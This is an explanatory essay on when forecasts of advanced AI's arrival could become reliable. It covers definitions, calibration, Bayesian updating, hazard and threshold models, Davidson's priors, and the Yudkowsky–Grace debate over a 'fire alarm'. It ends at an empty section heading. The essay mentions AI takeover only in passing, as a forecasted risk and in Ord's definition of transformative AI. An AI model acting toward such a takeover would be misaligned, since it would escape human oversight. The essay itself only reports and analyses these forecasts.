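# When forecasts of advanced AI's arrival might become reliable, and the limits of predicting the date

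## What is being forecast, and what would make a forecast reliable

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, most often the ability to do most or all of the work that people do. A forecaster may give it as a single year or, more informatively, as probabilities spread over many years. People have made such forecasts since the 1950s. A second-order forecast is a forecast of when, if ever, AI timelines will become accurate enough to rely on.

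Well-informed people still give dates decades apart for the arrival of advanced AI. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reported in November that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz put the chance of AI being able to fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looked at how OpenAI and Google use AI internally and concluded that influential forecasts badly overestimate what the systems can do on real research work. The philosopher Toby Ord notes in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has given 2045 as his median year for the full automation of remote work.

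Forecasters disagree only partly because they have access to different evidence. People with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often come to very different conclusions, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation report drafted mostly by language models. Track records can't settle the disagreement either, because on most definitions advanced AI has not yet arrived.

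### The targets

Forecasts differ partly because people are forecasting different things under similar names. The most cited survey target is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The survey also covered the full automation of labour, when machines could be built to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than workers. Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption".

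The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation by 2116, though the two dates ought to be close together because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. The wording of the questions may explain much of the gap. It was still 56 years (2042 against 2098) in the December 2024 round, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio.

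The abbreviation HLMI doesn't always refer to the same target either. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a paper on a 2019 survey, used it for *human-level* machine intelligence and set a lower bar, defined as machines that collectively beat the median paid human at more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks. The paper also includes the older wording for comparison. Even careful readers confuse these definitions. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, although the instruction about feasibility rules that out, and in one passage they credit Grace's survey with a definition from an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom.

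Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. Sarma and colleagues use the term mainly for systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, means AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs. The forecasting site Metaculus uses a four-part test that includes robotics. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that this test is both too hard and too easy, because an AI system that can do remote office work could fail it for lack of robotic skill, while one that passes could still be unable to do most remote jobs.

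Transformative AI is defined by its consequences. Sarma and colleagues trace the term to Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 used it for AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Ord defines it as AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and is powerful enough to take over the world if its aims conflicted with ours.

| What has to exist | Whose forecast | Even odds by |
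|---|---|---|
| AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Daniel Kokotajlo, quoted by Forethought | 2030 |
| AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Astral Codex Ten | 2034 |
| Transformative AI, in Ord's sense | Toby Ord, Forethought | 2038 |
| Full automation of remote work | Ege Erdil, quoted by Forethought | 2045 |
| HLMI | 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues | 2047 |
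| Full automation of labour | 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues | 2116 |

These figures date from different years, and some have changed since. Mowshowitz reports that by November 2026 the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, had dramatically shortened its timelines.

### Capability, deployment and social change

Two people can also agree on what kind of AI they are forecasting but predict the dates of different stages. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. A capability exists once some system has it, probably inside the company that built the system. Deployment comes when people have worked the capability into widely used products or workflows. Social transformation begins when it measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states. Computer scientists tend to forecast when a capability will exist, while economists tend to forecast its effects.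 So a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

How long the stages take is disputed. Sarma and colleagues note that productivity gains from electric power in American factories lagged its first adoption by two to four decades, but ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives even odds that less than ten years will pass between AI that *could* do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs and AI that *does* half of them. His median for the capability is 2034. Adding the median gap of ten years, which is only a rough procedure, puts the second event around 2044. Someone with a consistent view can therefore truthfully give either date, depending on which event they are asked about.

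Forecasters can agree on a definition and still disagree about the date. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra all forecast the year when AI could replace 99 percent of current fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, though Forethought shows that their ranges overlapped a good deal. Survey evidence points the same way. In *The AI expectations gap*, published by the AI company Anthropic, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 91 percent of the company's staff and 39 percent of US adults expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Yet the two groups drew much the same connection between AI doing more of their own work and higher unemployment. They disagreed mostly about how capable AI will become. Anthropic was surveying its own employees, who have both inside knowledge and a stake in the answer, so this is not a clean comparison of equally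 informed people.

### A threshold without an edge

Even a well-chosen target may have no exact date. In the Forethought essay, Ord compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers in the valley can see the cloud clearly and pack ropes for the low visibility. As they climb, the haze gradually thickens until they can see only ten metres ahead, and later it thins again. At some point they were inside the cloud, but none of them could name the step at which they entered it. The concept of the cloud was most useful to them from a distance, when they were preparing for the climb.

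In an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews, 22.3 percent answered that AGI already exists and 3.9 percent that it is not achievable, according to the Romanian site Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll is small and its definition of AGI is loose (a wide range of intellectual tasks, at the level of a well-trained person), so the percentages carry little weight. But they illustrate a practical difficulty for forecasters. If competent judges will differ by several years over when AGI arrived, there is no agreed date against which to check a forecast that claims to be accurate to within one year. A forecast that narrow needs a more precisely defined target, which may matter less.

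### Calibration, sharpness and the Brier score

A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a 70 percent probability happen about 70 percent of the time, and likewise for every other probability they use. Sharpness is how narrow or decisive the forecasts are. A useful forecaster needs both, because calibration alone is easy to achieve.

The Brier score measures the two together. For each question, take the stated probability p, subtract the outcome o (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) and square the result. The score is the average over N questions:

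Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

The Brier score measures the average squared difference between the probabilities forecast and what happened, with 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that didn't. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. For example, two people forecast whether each of ten AI milestones will be reached within a year, and five of them are. A cautious forecaster gives every milestone a 50 percent chance. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated and score 0.25, but they don't indicate which milestones are more likely to be reached. A bold forecaster gives 95 percent to five milestones and 5 percent to the other five. Three of the first five are reached, as are two of the others. The six good forecasts score 0.0025 each and the four bad ones score 0.9025 each, for an average of 0.3625, which is much worse than the cautious forecaster's score.

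The bold forecaster did have a little real information, though. Had they said 60 and 40 percent instead of 95 and 5, they would have scored 0.24 and won. Their overconfidence hid that information, and a reader who saw only the confident numbers could not have known this.

The usual measure for dates is the 80% interval, which runs from the year by which a forecaster gives the event a 10 percent chance to the year by which they give it 90 percent. If the forecaster is calibrated, about eight in ten such intervals contain the true date. A narrower interval makes a sharper forecast. Kokotajlo's interval, as Forethought gives it, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050, and Ord's runs from 3 to 100 years ahead. An interval stretching to the year 3000 would be more likely to contain the true date than either of these, but too wide to be useful.

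### Why one event cannot show calibration

Calibration can only be measured over many forecasts, and human-level AI will arrive at most once. A forecaster might be good, with 80% intervals that contain the true value 80 percent of the time, or overconfident, with intervals that contain it only half the time. If you consider the two equally likely and the event then falls inside the interval, the odds that the forecaster is good rise by a factor of 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and your confidence rises from 50 percent to about 62 percent. To reach 95 percent, you would need, on average, around fifteen intervals on separate events. Human-level AI will provide only one, and its result will come too late to help anyone prepare.

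Forecasters with early and confident dates are a partial exception, because their forecasts can be tested sooner. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in early 2025 that AI resembling a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would come "almost certainly no later than 2030". If it hasn't arrived by the start of 2031, that will be strong evidence against the reasoning behind his claim. It will be much weaker evidence for any particular later date, because it won't show whether someone who forecast 2045 had derived that date or guessed it.

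So people have to judge reliability by proxies, such as accuracy on questions that can be checked sooner, like next year's benchmark scores. But this accuracy may not show whose arrival dates to trust, because forecasters can agree on the benchmarks and still disagree about what follows from them. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later scored about the same on questions about 2025. The later group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

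Another proxy is whether the same method, such as extending a trend line, gave good dates for other technologies when it used only information available at the time, though AI may not resemble those technologies. A third is whether a narrower forecast holds up. If a method's 80% interval shrinks from forty years to ten, and later versions of the forecast stay within those ten years, the narrowing probably reflected real knowledge. If later versions fall outside, the narrowing was not justified.

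### Agreement

Agreement among experts doesn't by itself make their forecasts reliable, because averaging many opinions removes only the errors that people make independently. Suppose the error in each expert's date has a standard deviation of ten years, and any two experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5 because they read the same papers and trust the same charts. Averaging a thousand experts' dates reduces the standard deviation to about seven years, and adding a million more experts would barely reduce it further.

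Forecasts can converge because forecasters respond to the same evidence. Mowshowitz describes many people revising their dates in November 2026 in response to a single report from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They may have been right to do so, but if the report was misleading, they all made the same mistake, and their forecasts would agree just as closely.

The same mistake can be made with statistics. Grace and colleagues graph HLMI forecasts with a band around the average that is thinner for 2023 than for 2022, and they warn that this reflects a larger sample, not a convergence of opinion. A larger sample shows more precisely what the average researcher believes, but not whether that belief is true. Researchers may not know how far they disagree. In a survey whose individual answers ranged from a few years to centuries, 44 percent of those asked how much they differed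 from the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI replied "Not much".

### Missing knowledge and chance

Some of the uncertainty about the date is epistemic, meaning that it concerns facts that already hold but that nobody has established. These may include whether current methods can produce human-level AI at all, and the strength of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. Alexander calls the strength of this effect one of the biggest blank spots in his model, and doubts that anyone else knows it either. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) singles out such loops as a reason why reliable forecasts of AI progress are so hard to make. Experiments could in principle reduce epistemic uncertainty well before advanced AI arrives.

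Other uncertainty, called aleatory, lies in the world itself. A war over Taiwan could cut the supply of chips, or governments could agree to pause AI development. Studying today's AI systems more closely will not reveal whether these things will happen, because the people involved have not yet decided. In practice, the two kinds of uncertainty are hard to separate. Mowshowitz notes that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can dramatically change the dates, so even if the growth rate is knowable in principle, it may be impossible to measure precisely enough to predict a date.

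Surveys sometimes exclude part of the second kind by assumption. Grace and colleagues asked for HLMI dates assuming that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Their 2047 forecast is therefore conditional, and someone planning for the actual world should also allow for such disruptions.

### The second-order question

With these terms, we can ask precisely when AI timelines will become reliable. For example, if the target is HLMI, the method is trend extrapolation and the width is five years, the question is by what date, or how long before arrival, the method will give a trustworthy 80% interval no wider than five years. An interval is trustworthy if there are good grounds, available at the time, for expecting about eight in ten such intervals to contain the truth. Both requirements are needed, because a forecaster could otherwise qualify with a very wide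 interval, or with a narrow one that there is no good reason to trust.

The point at which forecasts become reliable can be given as a calendar date or as a lead time before arrival. Suppose a method becomes trustworthy three years before HLMI arrives. That happens in 2027 if HLMI comes in 2030, and in 2044 if it comes in 2047. Without knowing when HLMI will arrive, people in 2026 could not turn even a correct lead time into a date, so they would not know how long they had to wait for a reliable forecast. In the Forethought essay, Ord says the uncertainty is very unlikely to resolve until the events are upon us, which would make the useful lead time close to zero.

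## What theory says about when a forecast can narrow

An AI timeline can narrow before AI arrives only if the forecaster learns something that separates early dates from late ones. Probability theory limits how a consistent forecaster's views can change as she learns. How quickly her forecast narrows depends on the process that produces AI, and simple models of that process imply very different rates.

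### Today's probability is the average of tomorrow's

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2040 a 30 percent chance, but expects that by next month she will, on average, give it 40 percent. She then already has grounds for the higher figure and should adopt it now. So if she revises her opinions by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, her probability today must equal the expected value of her probability tomorrow:

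p(today) = E[p(tomorrow)]

Here E is the average over everything she might learn, weighted by how likely she thinks each possibility is. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves this way a martingale. Her possible upward and downward revisions balance once she weights them by size and probability, so she expects no change on average. But she can foresee that she will revise, and sometimes she knows when.

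Suppose advanced AI will arrive in either 2030 or 2060, and a decisive test in 2028 will show which. In 2026 a forecaster gives 2030 a 30 percent chance, so her expected date is 0.3 × 2030 + 0.7 × 2060 = 2051. The test has a 30 percent chance of moving that date 21 years earlier and a 70 percent chance of moving it nine years later. The expected change is zero, since 0.3 × 21 and 0.7 × 9 are both 6.3. In 2026 she has only a weak opinion about when AI will arrive, but she is certain that she will know in 2028.

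Few real tests are decisive. Suppose the test gives the right answer four times in five, whether the true date is 2030 or 2060. A result pointing to 2030 then raises her probability of 2030 from 30 to 63 percent, and a result pointing to 2060 lowers it to 10 percent. She has a 38 percent chance of seeing the first result and a 62 percent chance of seeing the second, so the average weighted by those chances is still 30 percent. She can still expect to learn something in 2028, but probably not enough to settle the date.

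The rule covers probabilities and expected values, but not medians, which are what most people quote. The forecaster's median in 2026 is 2060, because she gives that year more than half of her probability. The decisive test will either leave the median there or move it thirty years earlier, so it can only move earlier. A series of medians that all move the same way therefore doesn't prove that a forecaster is inconsistent.

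### How far a forecast should move

The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, used the martingale rule to work out how much a forecast should move in total. They measure the uncertainty in a probability p as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50 percent and zero at 0 or 100 percent. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in p. For anyone who updates by Bayes' rule, expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

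The proof takes one line of algebra. If the probability goes from p to q, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The forecaster already knows p, and the expected value of p − q is zero by the martingale rule, so the whole expression averages zero. No uncertainty remains once the question resolves, so someone who starts at 0.3 should expect total movement of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 by then. In the two-world example, the decisive test produces all of it at once: 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. The test that is right four times in five produces about 0.07 on average and leaves 0.14 for later evidence. The expected total would also be 0.21 if a thousand small clues settled the question.

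Augenblick and Rabin prove a matching result for quantities such as dates. The expected squared movement of the expected date equals the expected fall in the date's variance (the square of the standard deviation). In the two-world example both are 189, a standard deviation of nearly 14 years. So a forecaster cannot expect to become much surer of the date without expecting her own date to move a long way. Anyone who says that the date will be clear by 2028, and that their own forecast will hardly change by then, is claiming to be nearly certain already.

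A forecast that moves a lot without becoming more certain is also a warning sign. Augenblick and Rabin imagine a woman whose probability that the Republicans will win an election goes from 35 percent to 54, then 78, then back to 44. By their measure, her movement totals 0.21, but her uncertainty has risen slightly, from 0.23 to 0.25. One such sequence could be bad luck, but luck should average out over many questions. They examined more than three thousand people's forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events and found 20 percent more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair came close to the expected balance after they removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

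Overreaction to minor news is a likely source of the excess. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in experiments and in data from betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. People who follow AI closely see a lot of weak evidence, such as new benchmark scores or rumours about training runs. If they react the same way, their forecast dates will move too much in response to minor news and too little in response to important results.

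The test has two limits when the forecast is a date. First, probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, but dates have no such bounds. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values, however erratic, could come from a rational person whose range of possible outcomes was wide enough, so to judge whether someone's expected date has moved too much, you also need to know how uncertain they were at the start. Second, a forecaster can pass the test and still be wrong if she updates correctly but from mistaken assumptions about how the evidence arises.

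### Constant hazard

The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in the next year, given that it hasn't happened yet. Suppose the hazard for human-level AI is a constant 3.5 percent a year. The median wait is then about 20 years, and the 80 percent interval runs from 3 to 66 years ahead. If human-level AI still hasn't arrived ten years later, the median wait and the interval are the same as before, counted from that date.

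A comment on the LessWrong copy of Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) gives the example of a 20-sided die. Someone rolling until a 1 comes up always expects to need 20 more rolls, even just before the roll that succeeds. They know in advance that their estimate will be wrong at that point, but they can't use this knowledge to improve it.

The expected date moves a year later with every year in which AI doesn't arrive. This is consistent with the rule on expected revisions, because each year there is also a 3.5 percent chance that AI arrives and the expected date moves nearly 28 years earlier. The likely small change and the unlikely large one balance. So forecasters who placed human-level AI some 15 to 25 years ahead, decade after decade, may have been rational, unless they also claimed to be making progress towards a known goal.

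A constant hazard is hard to believe as a literal description of AI, because it implies that seventy years of research have brought the goal no closer. It is more plausible if the field lacks only a single insight that could come to someone at any time.

### Progress towards a known threshold

Suppose that progress is measurable and everyone knows how much is needed. Yearly progress varies randomly, with a mean of one unit and a standard deviation of one unit, and AI arrives when the total reaches a fixed threshold. If the threshold is D units away, the expected wait is D years, and the standard deviation of the arrival date is the square root of D, in years. That standard deviation is about 4.5 years when the threshold is 20 units away and 2.2 years when it is five units away.

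In this world, forecasts behave as people hope they will. The 80% interval is about 11 years wide when 20 units remain and a little over five years wide when five remain. The forecaster can also say roughly when it will have narrowed that far, because she expects to cover the 15 units in between in about 15 years, give or take four. Her expected date will move by about a year in a typical year, but these movements come from real setbacks and advances, and each one resolves some of the uncertainty about the date.

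The model requires a scale on which AI progress is steady and an agreed point on that scale at which the stated level of AI has arrived. Both of these may not exist. The best-known attempt at such a scale is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete.

### Progress towards an unknown threshold

Without the second of these, progress is as steady as before, but the forecaster can only estimate that the threshold is 20 units away, with a standard deviation of ten units. The variances from the two sources of uncertainty add, so the standard deviation of the date is √(20 + 10²), or about 11 years. Better measurements of progress would barely narrow the forecast, because the standard deviation would still be ten years even if progress were perfectly regular.

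The uncertainty about the date stays large until someone locates the threshold. Years without arrival rule out only the lowest thresholds, which raises the average of those that remain. After ten years of average progress, the forecaster's expected remaining distance is therefore about 13 units, not ten. Her expected date has moved more than two years later, even though research has gone as planned, and the standard deviation has fallen only to about nine years. If an experiment at the start had shown that the threshold was 20 units away, the standard deviation would have dropped at once from 11 years to 4.5.

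Epoch AI's review of timeline models describes one built this way. It starts with a guess at what fraction of the necessary discoveries researchers have already made, and assumes they will make the rest at the steady rate seen since 1945. This gives an 8 percent chance of advanced AI by 2050 and a median arrival date after the year 3000. Progress could be slower than the model assumes, since the easy discoveries may have come first, or faster, since growing investment could speed up the rest. But the long delay comes largely from the starting guess, which allows for a very large number of missing discoveries. When Epoch's staff weighted five models by how much they trusted each, they gave this one 3 percent.

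### Laplace's rule and Davidson's priors

A forecaster who knows neither the hazard rate nor the distance could try to infer the rate from past failures. Under a rule proposed by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, the forecaster treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and starts by considering every value of that chance from 0 to 1 equally likely. After n failures and no successes, the probability that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n + 2), and the probability of no success in the next k trials is (n + 1)/(n + 1 + k).

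If AI research is dated from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, it had gone 70 years without success by 2026. Setting the second formula to one half gives a median of 71 more years, or 2097. The 80% interval runs from 8 to 639 years ahead. Each further year of failure lowers the estimated chance of success in any given year. This moves the median date two years later and widens the interval by almost nine years, so a forecast based on this rule would keep getting less precise until AI arrived.

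Davidson (2021) started from Laplace's rule in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, and found it badly flawed for forecasting AGI. Applied in 2020, the rule gives AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2036. But it also implies that in 1956 AGI had a 50 percent chance of arriving within a year and a 91 percent chance within ten. If each month counts as a trial instead of each year, the ten-year figure rises to 99 percent. These early probabilities are much too high, given how long ambitious research takes.

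Davidson therefore let the forecaster choose the starting point. If the chance of success on the first trial is 1/N, the chance after n failures is

1/(N + n/v)

where v sets how quickly failures lower the estimate. (Davidson calls it the number of virtual successes, as if the forecaster had seen some before starting. Laplace's rule is the case N = 2, v = 1.) He constrained N by comparing AGI with other cases, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He listed 11 of these, with a median completion time of 75 years. He judged all his comparisons to be fairly weak evidence and settled on a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central figure.

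That central figure, with v = 1, gives a 4 percent chance of AGI by 2036. When a forecaster starts with a modest expectation of AGI, past failures lower it only slightly. Under Davidson's central figure, 64 failures cut the yearly chance from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364, whereas under Laplace's rule they cut it from 1 in 2 to 1 in 66.

Davidson also defined trials by growth in researchers' total working time, or in the computing power used for AI, instead of by calendar years. Both were rising fast, so the following years would contain many more trials, and his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 rose to 8 percent using working time and 15 percent using computing power. After averaging over his versions and allowing some chance that AGI is impossible, he arrived at about 8 percent by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. With other inputs he found plausible, the 2036 figure ranged from 1 to 18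 percent.

One reader, commenting on the LessWrong copy of Epoch AI's explainer *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), objected that research has no clear first trial, and that the probability of success on one trial is useless as a guide to the rest. Davidson answers part of this objection by arguing that if the forecaster fixes the chance of success over the first 20 years, it hardly matters whether she divides them into years or months. He also argues that the trials need not be literally real, because the method amounts to choosing a probability distribution over the total effort AGI will take. He accepts that this choice is still a matter of judgement.

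The framework excludes evidence about how close researchers are to AGI. Davidson counted this as a weakness and thought it made his near-term figures too high in 2021, when the best systems fell far short of AGI. If later systems have come close, the same omission would make the figures too low. He also notes that the framework can't express the belief that AGI will probably come between 2050 and 2070. Someone using it can revise the odds each year but will never arrive at a narrow range of dates.

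### Which models allow a second-order forecast

These are the 80% intervals under each model, in years ahead, at the start and ten years later if AI has still not arrived. The figures for the two threshold models assume average progress over those ten years.

| Model | At the start | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard of 3.5% a year | 3 to 66 | 3 to 66 |
| Known threshold, 20 units away | 15 to 26 | 6 to 14 |
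| Unknown threshold, about 20 units away | 7 to 35 | 2 to 25 |
| Laplace's rule, after 70 failures | 8 to 639 | 9 to 729 |

Only a known threshold allows the second-order forecast that people want, an approximate date by which the interval will be narrow. Constant hazard and Laplace's rule also allow a second-order forecast, but it is that no useful narrowing will happen before AI arrives. If the threshold is unknown, when the interval will narrow depends on when someone finds out how much is left to do. If an experiment would settle that and researchers have a date for it, a forecaster can treat that date as she treated the test in the two-world example. Otherwise, she would have to predict when someone will make that discovery before she could predict when the interval will narrow.

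Nobody knows which model is closest to the truth, and waiting to see whether AI arrives does little to settle the question. Ten years without AI would have a probability of about 70 percent under constant hazard and nearly 100 percent under the known threshold. If you gave the two models even odds and could see only whether AI had arrived, those ten years would raise your confidence in the known threshold from 50 to just 59 percent. To tell the models apart, you need evidence about the process itself, above all whether progress on some measure has a stable relation to the goal.

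The models' forecasts also become similar over time. Davidson tested versions in which researchers must complete several steps in sequence. In these versions, the chance of success in the next year starts very low, rises to a peak and then slowly declines. After a few decades they agreed with his simpler versions to within a factor of two, because the forecaster does not know how many steps remain and it could be just one. Dividing the problem into stages helps only if the forecaster can tell which stage researchers have reached.

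*When Decay Meets Stakes* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests measuring how forecasting skill declines over longer horizons, rather than modeling the arrival process. In its simplest version, skill at a horizon of h years is e^(−kh), where the constant k is estimated from old predictions, such as those made in 2010 about AI in 2020. If k were 0.05, skill would halve about every 14 years. The post gives no estimate of k for AI. A measured value would also be an average over many small questions, and human-level AI might be harder to predict.

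### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that predicting the future course of history is impossible in principle. He reasoned that the growth of human knowledge strongly influences history, and that no rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow, because people cannot anticipate today what they will know only tomorrow. For example, a person who could fully describe how the wheel will work would already have invented it.

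Applied to AI, the argument is that nobody can predict the date of AGI because it depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet and nobody can predict. The premise that new discoveries are needed is open to dispute. If existing methods would produce human-level AI given enough computing power and data, the date depends mostly on investment and construction, which people can forecast fairly well. But no one has established whether existing methods are enough. This is the unknown threshold again, and it means that part of what a forecaster needs to know has yet to be discovered.

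The second premise confuses predicting what people will discover with predicting when they will discover it. You can't say how the missing part of AGI works without making the discovery, but you need only a view about how often comparable efforts succeed to say that there is a 10 percent chance of someone making it in the next decade. Davidson tried to supply such a view. Popper himself accepted that some social predictions are possible, such as predictions of what will happen if certain conditions hold.

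The surviving part of the argument is close to the martingale rule. A forecaster can't know what she will conclude next year, because if she did, she would conclude it now. This limit rules out certainty about the date, and it may rule out a narrow interval if the missing discoveries are large. It still allows her to give calibrated probabilities and to know in advance that a particular year's evidence will be especially informative.

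### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing researcher on AI risk, makes a claim more specific to AI. He predicts that no event before AGI itself will make everyone agree that it is near. He is answering people who want to postpone work on AI safety until AGI is closer. His argument is partly social, about what people will admit to one another, and partly about what anyone can know.

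The social part of Yudkowsky's argument starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students reacted 75 percent of the time when they were alone, but only 10 percent of the time when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky thinks this happens because people don't want to look frightened, so they watch one another staying calm. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, since most alarms are false, but he thinks it lets everyone know that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. He expects the evidence about AGI to be like smoke, always open to argument.

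One premise of the part about knowledge is that even the people who make a breakthrough often don't see it coming. Yudkowsky cites cases such as Wilbur Wright, who thought in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away and flew two years later. Because Yudkowsky chose these cases for being surprises, they show that experts can be badly wrong about a breakthrough only a few years away, but not how often they are.

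He adds that a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know, while most people who give dates have only average knowledge. If so, outsiders' doubts are weak evidence of how close the leading project is. The premise is strongest if one secretive team is far ahead, and weaker if several teams are close together and release products that outsiders can test.

Another of Yudkowsky's premises is that researchers judge how hard AGI would be with the tools they have, and forget how fast the tools improve. He recalls asking a panel of well-known researchers, who had agreed that AGI was far off, for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively offered examples. He concluded that most talk of distant AGI rests on no model. He also cites the gap between the medians for HLMI and for full automation of labour,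 which was 77 years in an earlier survey by Grace and colleagues. Respondents had first dated the automation of several particular jobs, and a commenter suggested that they may simply have wanted to put full automation later than those. The anecdote and the survey suggest that those experts' dates were poor, but they don't show that a better method couldn't produce good ones.

Yudkowsky's most important premise about when forecasts can narrow is that we can't tell from milestones how far there is to go. When the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, people learned something about progress in AI, but also that a computer could play chess well without much general ability. Yudkowsky took the success of AlphaGo, DeepMind's system for the board game Go, as a better sign of generality. Even so, he writes, we would need to watch something like a thousand Earths to learn whether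 a win at Go reliably comes ten years before AGI. To know that AGI is decades away, we would have to know which pieces are missing and how hard each is to find, and he doubts that anyone will know this "until the puzzle is complete". His argument combines the unknown threshold with the claim that researchers will locate it too late.

The claim could be wrong if researchers find the threshold early, for instance by identifying an ability that today's systems lack and tracking progress towards it. Yudkowsky gives reasons to doubt that they will, but no proof. He thinks confident predictions of timing are rarely possible "beyond a one- or two-year horizon", and that even within that horizon, others wouldn't know which forecasters to believe. Most people would then have almost no useful warning, much as Ord expects.

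One of Yudkowsky's predictions has been partly tested. He listed the signs that sceptical scientists said would convince them, including an AI that seemed smart in conversation, and remarked that by then the AI would already be an AGI. A later commenter wrote that ChatGPT did seem smart in conversation, and asked whether that made it an AGI. Few people thought so, which suggests that Yudkowsky was wrong to equate this sign with AGI. But it supports his wider point, because scientists had named the sign in advance and still didn't agree on what it meant when it appeared.

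The strength of the claim depends on what counts as an alarm. Another forum post, *AI Fire Alarm Scenarios*, defines one as an event that makes 90 percent of AI researchers sound more worried than the writer Brian Christian did at the time. The post describes such an event as quite possible, but it also describes its probabilities as guesses. Getting nearly all researchers to worry would be easier than getting them to agree on the date.

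### Grace's reply

Katja Grace, who led the HLMI survey, accepts about half of Yudkowsky's essay but rejects the part about alarms. In *Beyond fire alarms* (Grace, 2021), she argues that even real fire alarms don't reliably create the common knowledge he describes. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed in the room even though a fire alarm was also ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do. She adds a collection of social media posts about ignored alarms. This is thin evidence on how often alarms fail, but a few clear failures are enough to show that an alarm doesn't automatically create common knowledge.

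Grace agrees that people respond less to danger when others are watching, but she thinks this slows them down without paralysing them. As evidence and discussion grow, some people speak up early despite the embarrassment, which makes it easier for the next person. According to a reader's summary of *Beyond fire alarms* on LessWrong, she found no single moment at which it became acceptable to worry about climate change, the ozone hole, recombinant DNA, COVID or nuclear weapons, but people took great care over all of them. If those cases are a fair guide, people don't need an alarm before they act on AI, and can decide how much evidence is enough for them as it builds up.

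Grace also disagrees with Yudkowsky about what people will know. He expects them to stay about as uncertain as they are now until almost the end, while she expects the evidence, and the way people discuss it, to keep changing until AGI arrives. Signs that AI is powerful or dangerous could persuade most people to prepare without helping them predict the year. Forecasters could narrow their date ranges much further only if some of the new evidence showed how much work remained, and Grace's examples of other risks don't show that it will.

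## Past predictions of human-level AI

People have been predicting when human-level AI will arrive since the 1950s, and enough of the predicted dates have passed for researchers to look for patterns in them. The best-known attempt is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Its most striking conclusion, that experts' predictions are indistinguishable from non-experts', came from a misread spreadsheet, but its data are still useful.

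### Ninety-five dates

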